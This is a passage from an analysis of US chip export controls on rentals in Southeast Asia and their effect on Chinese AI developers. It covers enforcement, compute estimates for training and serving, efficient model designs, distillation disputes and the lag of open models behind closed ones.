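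The security argument for this difference is that the US government can more easily inspect and punish an American company. The difference also gives American companies a large commercial advantage. In May 2025 the Trump administration criticised the AI Diffusion Rule for burdening companies. Eighteen months later it imposed a licence requirement on many of the same customers in Southeast Asia, though the new requirement covered five countries instead of most of the world and set no national quotas.

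CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) links the US focus on the region to its use by Chinese firms. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, reports that Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand had attracted billions of dollars in promised investment from American and Chinese technology companies. Operators that built for Chinese tenants are the most exposed. DayOne, a Singapore company, earned 69 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from one customer, which Reuters believed to be ByteDance, and 84 per cent from its two largest. It raised another $3.67 billion in October to expand in Malaysia, 황 reported.

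If such a tenant leaves, the operator still has to repay its loans. For this reason, Garcia Herrero counts the lenders among the losers, along with Chinese AI companies. The large American cloud companies pay for much of their construction from their own cash flow. Costs will also vary within Southeast Asia, because an operator with many American customers may be able to replace its Chinese ones, while one that built for a single tenant may not.

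The US government could answer that these operators chose a business that depended on a gap in its controls. That answer is fair for a company such as Megaspeed, but less so for a Thai university or an Indonesian bank that has no Chinese customers and now has to wait for a licence too.

### Can BIS enforce it?

To enforce the threshold, BIS has to find out who is using chips in private data centres worldwide. A cluster of 758 H100s uses roughly one megawatt, at about 1.3 kilowatts per chip including the rest of the server. Large AI data centres use hundreds of megawatts, so a cluster just over the limit could take up a small part of one. Using the cluster creates no customs record, and a Chinese developer can sign the contract through a company in a third country.

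Large clusters are easier to find. A data centre with 50,000 H100s needs a power connection of about 65 megawatts and usually a bank loan, and the operator has to buy its servers from one of a few manufacturers. Each of these suppliers now has a reason to ask about Chinese tenants, because a supplier that knows about them may itself need a licence. Since late November, companies have acted on their own well before any BIS inspection.

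BIS also threatened governments. If a country tolerates evasion, the United States may restrict imports from it, require more licences for its chips or downgrade its status in the export control system. BIS may also put individual companies on the Entity List, as it did with Megaspeed and six others within a week of publishing the rule. These threats could persuade Malaysia or Thailand to police their own data centres, which would help more than anything BIS can do from Washington. But carrying them out would hurt countries that also host American companies, so governments may doubt that BIS would do it.

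### The first weeks

Companies pulled back at once. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reported on 1 December that NVIDIA had told partners in Southeast Asia of a temporary halt to shipments. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the South Korean business newspaper Chosun Biz that NVIDIA had told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the region's four listed countries. They also cite reports that Dell and Supermicro could not deliver servers that customers there had already ordered, and that banks had paused loans for related projects.

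By early December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, AIAIAI.FYI reported. At $2 per hour for each H100, that sum would rent about 718,000 of them for one year or 240,000 for three. Large customers often sign for several years, so the three-year figure is a better guide. It is roughly a quarter of what Chinese companies were renting. The comparison is rough because newer chips cost more per hour and some of the delayed business may go ahead once operators have licences.

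Some operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and others are looking for new customers. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports falling rents for the B300, one of NVIDIA's newest chips. The head of Liquid Compute said that Asian data centres were "trying to broker it into the US". If American developers take over this capacity, the rule will have moved computing power from Chinese companies to their competitors, as its drafters intended. Falling rents suggest that this transfer takes time even when chips are scarce.

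Chinese developers will probably divide their work by location. SemiAnalysis expects that they may train models in China and run them abroad, AIAIAI.FYI reported. This makes sense under the new rule, since they can spread inference over many small sites but not a big training run. It also fits Beijing's reported plan to admit limited numbers of H200s for training. But they would lose the Blackwell clusters they had been renting and depend more on Huawei's limited production and whatever H200s Beijing lets in.

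### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could give the controls a firmer legal basis by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which had passed the House but not the Senate when BIS issued its rule. The House did not include the act among the three export control bills it added to its defence bill. Nanos and colleagues still listed it as forthcoming legislation on 4 December.

The act matters less now that BIS has used its existing powers to restrict rentals, but it could still fill gaps in the rule. BIS can regulate a rental only through a shipment, a resale or a change in how someone uses a chip. The act would give it direct authority over remote access, so it could require a licence for an old contract that involves none of these, and possibly for a Chinese company's use of chips in Texas. An act of Congress would also be harder to undo. BIS issued the November rule without notice,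 and a later administration could suspend it in the same way, as this one suspended the AI Diffusion Rule.

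## What Chinese developers could train and serve by the end of 2026

BIS restricted the rental of chips abroad only after Chinese developers had trained a generation of models close to the best American ones. DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8 three days later. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and Qwen 3.8 has 2.4 trillion, according to the investor Tunguz (2026), so each is more than three times the size of DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published the model's weights on 4 November. ByteDance keeps its main Doubao models closed, so most of the comparisons below omit it.

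Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open model at the end of 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 64 days before Moonshot published the weights. For Kimi K3, the lag was 95 days.

At 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 1,400 gigabytes of memory. One server with eight B200s could hold it, with 40 gigabytes left for users' conversations. A company limited to H200s or H20s would need two servers.

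The sizes do not indicate which chips trained the models. The White House official who accused Moonshot of using banned NVIDIA chips had not coordinated the accusation with the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Stanciuc. Chinese companies could legally rent Blackwell chips at the time, so Kimi K3's strength is not in itself evidence of smuggling.

### What a training run of this size takes

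A rough estimate is possible. Kimi K2, Moonshot's model of 2025, used about 3 per cent of its trillion weights for each token. Suppose a model with 2.8 trillion weights uses the same share, or 90 billion, and the developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens, twice as many as DeepSeek-V3. At six operations per weight for each token, the run takes

6 × 90 billion × 30 trillion = 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations

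or a little over four times as many as the main run of DeepSeek-V3. The active share and the number of tokens are assumptions, not Moonshot's figures.

The table shows how long the run would take on clusters that Chinese companies have had or could get. It assumes DeepSeek's efficiency for NVIDIA chips, about 39 per cent of the advertised 16-bit speed, and 30 per cent for Huawei's, which Huawei reported in 2025 for training its Pangu Ultra MoE model.

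| Chips | Days |
|---|---|
| 757 H100s, the most a data centre can rent to Chinese companies without a licence | 642 |
| 2,048 H800s, DeepSeek's cluster for V3 | 237 |
| 2,304 Blackwell chips, as in the INF Tech deal in Indonesia | 93 |
| 10,000 H200s, one company's reported imports in 2026 | 49 |
| About 113,000 Ascends at Huawei's Horinger site | 8 |

Any company that received 10,000 H200s could therefore complete the final run. But a developer also needs computing power for experiments and reinforcement learning. If these together take three times as much as the final run, the total time rises from 49 days to more than six months. A company with ten times as many chips could finish in under three weeks, or test many more ideas in the same six months.

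Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, derived the Horinger figure from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on the roofs of four buildings in Inner Mongolia and estimated, from how much heat the units could remove, that the site has 286 megawatts of power for computing equipment. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips filled the three buildings already running. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s.

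Eight days is a best case, because the site probably serves many customers and nobody has reported training one model on all of it. Huawei's published run was much smaller, using about 6,000 Ascends to train Pangu Ultra MoE, a model slightly larger than DeepSeek-V3, at 1.46 million tokens per second. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s at an average of 3.2 million tokens per second. Each Ascend therefore processed about a sixth as many tokens per second as an H800.

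The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train the successor to its R1 model on Ascend chips, met persistent technical problems, and returned to NVIDIA chips for training while keeping Ascends for inference. The failed attempt delayed the model.

However, DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). Together, these would have the processing power of about 80,000 H100s and the memory bandwidth of about 190,000, which suits them better to generating text than to training. The order would take half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Most of that output depends on Chinese high-bandwidth memory that no company was making in volume in late November.

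### Designs that save memory and computation

Chinese developers have responded to the shortage partly by designing models that need less hardware. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, the researcher Kyle Chan cited mixture-of-experts models, DeepSeek's sparse attention and Moonshot's hybrid linear attention as examples.

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, which saves most of the arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues count 250 billion operations per token for training DeepSeek-V3, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has fewer weights but uses all of them. Moonshot prepared its Kimi K2 Thinking model to run at 4-bit precision, below the 8-bit precision of DeepSeek-V3, and said this roughly doubled the speed of generation.

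Other designs shrink the KV cache, the record that the chip rereads for every new token. Instead of full keys and values, DeepSeek's models store a compressed list of 576 numbers per token in each layer, from which the model can recover what it needs. In DeepSeek-V3, with 61 layers and two bytes per number, this comes to

576 × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token

or about a fifth of what Llama 3 70B needs. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that the method had cut the cache of its V2 model by 93 per cent compared with its previous model.

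Sparse attention, which DeepSeek introduced in September 2025, reduces how much of this record the chip has to read. A small indexer network scores every earlier token for relevance, and the model reads the full record for only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. DeepSeek cut its API prices by more than half when it released the first model with this design.

Moonshot's hybrid linear attention replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size summary in some layers, including three out of every four in a test model called Kimi Linear. Moonshot reported that the model used up to 75 per cent less cache and generated text up to six times as fast when handling a million tokens.

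How much these designs save depends on how many people use the model at once. The table starts with a hypothetical model that has 671 billion 16-bit weights, as many as DeepSeek-V3, uses all of them for every token, and has a cache like Llama 3 70B's. It then adds one saving at a time. The figures are the gigabytes the chips read per generated token when every user has a 100,000-token conversation.

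| Design | One user | 128 users |
|---|---|---|
| All weights used, at 16 bits | 1,375 | 43 |
| With experts | 107 | 43 |
| With 8-bit weights | 70 | 38 |
| With a compressed cache | 44 | 12 |
| With sparse attention | 38 | 6 |

With one user, the experts account for most of the savings in memory traffic. With 128 users they save almost none, because the users' tokens go to different experts and the chips have to read nearly all of them. The two changes to attention then matter most, since each user has a separate cache. Together, those changes cut the reading from 38 gigabytes per token to 6. That is a proportionally larger cut than the H20's memory bandwidth would have taken if NVIDIA had slowed it to the April 2025 limit.

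But compression requires more arithmetic. The chip compares each new token with the compressed record in 128 ways, which takes about 240 operations for every byte it reads. In the time it takes to read a byte, an H100 can do about 295 operations at 16-bit precision, but an H20 can do only 37. On an H20, the arithmetic for a long conversation therefore takes more than six times as long as the reading, and processing speed is again the limit. Sparse attention reduces this arithmetic too, because the model makes the full comparison with far fewer tokens. It does not save storage, because any token might turn out to be relevant and the chip has to keep them all.

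The export controls cannot explain all of this. Google researchers published the modern form of the mixture-of-experts design in 2017, five years before the first chip rule, and OpenAI described a form of sparse attention in 2019. OpenAI's gpt-oss models of August 2025 use a mixture of experts, store most of their weights at about 4 bits, and limit attention to recent text in half of their layers. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion at a time. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) covers ten designs from early 2026, including Trinity Large, from the American start-up Arcee AI.

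American companies also pay for chips and electricity, so they have good reason to use both efficiently. The controls probably changed how early and how far Chinese developers pushed these methods. DeepSeek developed and published both compressed attention and the indexer. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise attributes the direction of Chinese work to both constraints on the industry and Beijing's own policy.

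### Serving users with too few chips

DeepSeek has published the most detailed account of the hardware a Chinese AI service needs. Over 24 hours in late February 2025, it served its V3 and R1 models on an average of 227 servers, or about 1,800 H800 chips. The models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. During generation, each chip averaged about 1,850 output tokens per second across all its users.

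Huawei's chips can reach similar speeds. In June 2025, Huawei and the Chinese cloud company SiliconFlow reported that an Ascend 910C generated 1,943 tokens per second when running DeepSeek-R1, with each user waiting less than 50 milliseconds per token. When they lowered the limit to 15 milliseconds, the speed fell to 538 tokens per second. The 1,943 figure comes from a controlled test and DeepSeek's is an average from a live service, so they don't show that the 910C is faster. They are consistent with the two chips' similar memory bandwidth, and they explain why DeepSeek could use Ascends for inference but struggled to train on them.

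ByteDance said in December 2025 that its Doubao models were processing more than 50 trillion tokens a day. Processing that many at DeepSeek's efficiency would take about 117,000 Nvidia H800s. The real number could be much higher or lower, because Doubao's models differ in size from DeepSeek's.

Several companies have had to limit their services:

- DeepSeek stopped selling credit for its programming interface for some weeks in February 2025 because it was short of servers.
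- Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, cut daily sales of its coding subscription to a fifth in January 2026, and raised the price by at least 30 per cent the next month.
- Tencent told investors in November 2025 that it would spend less than planned that year because it could not get enough AI chips.

Chinese executives have complained about the chip shortage for years. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said his team used most of its computing power to meet customers' demand, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to next-generation research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American laboratories within three to five years at 20 per cent or less.

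Executives have an interest in blaming chips for a lag, and American companies run short too. Microsoft told investors in October 2025 that it expected to lack capacity until at least the middle of 2026. Unlike Chinese developers, however, Microsoft can order NVIDIA's newest chips and wait for them. It also has more money. Chan compares Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. He attributes the shortage at Chinese start-ups to limited capital as well as export controls.

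Prices are a poor guide to the chip shortage. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open model cost 60 per cent as much as the leading closed one and scored three points lower on a widely used index. Anyone can download an open model and offer it to customers, so competing hosts keep the price down even when the developer is very short of chips and would otherwise be expected to charge more. Sparse attention and sparse experts also lower the cost of each answer.

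Chinese developers can also get around the chip shortage by publishing their models' weights. American cloud companies already run Chinese models on American chips (Bresnick 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*). The November rule does not stop this, because an American host that runs Kimi K3.1 Pro for a bank in Ohio does not give Moonshot access to the host's chips. Moonshot's design gains users and influence, but the host collects most of the money and sees how people use the model.

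A developer whose model runs mostly on other companies' servers gets less user feedback and less revenue, which could affect its later models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, expects closed laboratories to gain an advantage by training their models directly on feedback from users. It also regards the long-term contest as mainly economic, because revenue pays for the next round of investment.

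### How far behind Chinese models were

Raschka's figure of about three months comes from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines many public tests. For each open model, Raschka finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The top-scoring model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

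The lag is smallest on the day a new model comes out and grows by a day every day until the next one, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's went from 64 days to 93 within a month. Measuring from the release of the weights makes Moonshot look a little slower than it was, since customers could use the model in October. The true lag could also be longer than measured because, as Raschka notes, American laboratories may have reached the same score earlier with models they kept private.

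An average over several releases is therefore more informative. Epoch AI finds that the best open models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on its general index since January 2026. Mozilla calculates a lag of 4.4 months in the length of tasks that models can complete, which means that the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open one can at any given time.

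The gap was wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on an index of cybersecurity tests alone and finds that the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported this result in *The Epoch Brief* in October, before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

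Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, seems to have done better. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two models performed about equally on three new networks, although neither finished the hardest one. Moonshot published its model's weights about five months after Mythos 5, which dates from June. In July, AISI had estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, and it considers the gap broadly unchanged.

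Even a stable gap lets dangerous abilities spread. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 used published fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each.

Public benchmarks probably understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models* finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Developers can tune a model to public tests, either on purpose or by training on text that contains the answers. Developers of closed models can do this too, but the results suggest it affects open models more.

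These measures don't show how many people a developer can serve, how fast its model answers or how much the model costs to run. A company with a single server could match the best score in the world. The lag of open models is also not the same as the lag of Chinese models, because ByteDance could have a closed model that is stronger than Moonshot's open one.

### American and Chinese computing power

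The gap in computing power is much larger. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that the United States has 72 per cent of the AI computing power delivered worldwide since 2022 and China has about 10 per cent, a ratio of about seven to one. The analyst Dan Wang also gave a ratio of roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses nine to one.

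These totals depend on how the researcher counts rented chips. Counting by location leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia, which were probably more than a fifth of their supply in 2026. It also includes chips that foreign customers use in the US total. The restriction on renting should bring the computing power Chinese companies can use closer to what is inside China.

Total processing power also doesn't show how well different chips serve models. Bogaart and colleagues note that newer chips can improve inference by far more than their processing speed suggests. The total understates the serving capacity of China's many H20s, but it also understates that of Blackwell racks, most of which are in the United States.

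The largest sites show the same imbalance. Colossus 2, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee, has about 14 times the computing power of Horinger, which is probably one of the biggest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

New AI computing capacity worldwide has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If American capacity grew at that rate, the United States had a seventh of its present total a little over two years ago. That ratio therefore put China about two years behind in computing power. Its best models were three to ten months behind, depending on the test.

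### Do the small gaps mean the controls failed?

Critics can argue that the controls failed if their purpose was to keep China from building models near the frontier. Four years after the first rule, a Chinese company matched an American model barely two months old. The gap has not grown over time either. In SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, DeepSeek-V3 scored almost the same in December 2024 as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days behind in January 2025, and Moonshot's two 2026 models were both closer than that.

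Defenders reply that the controls had hardly been in force, because Chinese companies had bought, rented or smuggled American chips all along. On this view, Kimi K3 shows what a good laboratory can do with American chips, but is little evidence of what it could do without them. CEPA's *America's AI advantage depends on competition and compute* accepts that Chinese and American models are approaching parity, but concludes that computing power will now decide the contest.

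The ratio of computing power supports part of this defence. One training run uses a small share of a country's chips, so a country with a seventh of the total can still produce a few excellent models. But its laboratories can probably run fewer experiments and serve fewer users, which is consistent with Lin's complaint and the limits on subscriptions.

Still, the shortage had not kept ByteDance from running one of the largest AI services in the world by the end of 2025. In December, it reported processing more than 50 trillion tokens a day. Google had reported 1.3 quadrillion a month, or about 43 trillion a day, in October. ByteDance may have used much less computing power than Google, because companies count tokens differently and a token from a small model takes far less computation than one from a large model.

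Another explanation for the small gap is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot.

If an exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, Moonshot collected 6.8 billion tokens. One server with eight H20s could generate that much in about nine days, at the speed calculated earlier for a model with 70 billion weights. Distillation therefore saves little of the computing power needed to generate text. It is valuable because the answers come from a better model, which can spare a developer many of the experiments needed to learn how to teach a skill, so it is most useful to a laboratory with good engineers and too few chips.

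How much Kimi K3 owes to distillation is disputed. CEPA reports that technology companies, later joined by OpenAI, rejected the charge that the model was built on stolen material. In the same letter, which opposed a ban on open weights, they said every major laboratory uses distillation. Anthropic wants the US government to disrupt distillation and tighten the chip controls. It competes with Moonshot and would gain from either measure.

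Amazon's Ergo makes both readings less certain. Amazon can buy any chip NVIDIA sells and also makes its own, yet Ergo was 175 days behind the leading closed models when it was released on 1 December, nearly three times as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro had been. A developer's lag is therefore not a reliable measure of its chip supply, because skill, priorities and release timing also affect it. For the same reason, comparing Moonshot with Anthropic cannot show how far the controls have set China back. That would require comparing Moonshot's models with the ones it would have built with unrestricted access to chips, which nobody can observe.

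The small gap shows that the controls have not kept Chinese models well behind. They could still have made those models later, fewer or harder to serve, and they probably did, since the laboratories' own accounts and the limits on sales both point to a real shortage. The size of the effect is unknown.

The American advantage in computing power may also grow more important. Parrack argues that as AI systems do more of the research, extra chips can run more AI researchers, so a lead in computing power becomes a lead in research speed. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies keep theirs separate. At a ratio of nine to one, five American companies with equal shares would each still have almost twice as much computing power as all of China.

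The coming year should provide better evidence, because the grace period for existing rentals ends on 17 February 2027 and American laboratories are trying to block distillation. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to as much as nine months. If it does, Chinese developers probably relied on American chips and models to stay close earlier. If they stay three or four months behind while training mainly on Ascends, the critics will have a much stronger case.

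Both changes come at the same time, so a growing lag alone would not show which one caused it. Losing chips should first lead to slower answers, higher prices and limits on new customers, since a developer can protect its main training run by taking chips away from users. Losing access to American models' answers should hurt new models even at a company with plenty of chips, and the effect should show most on private tests. Models trained on rented Blackwells and on Huawei chips built with stockpiled memory will also reach the public months after their developers lose access to that hardware, so scores from early 2027 will still reflect the old supply. Moonshot and Alibaba could settle much of the question sooner by publishing the chips and GPU-hours used for their models, as DeepSeek did for V3.
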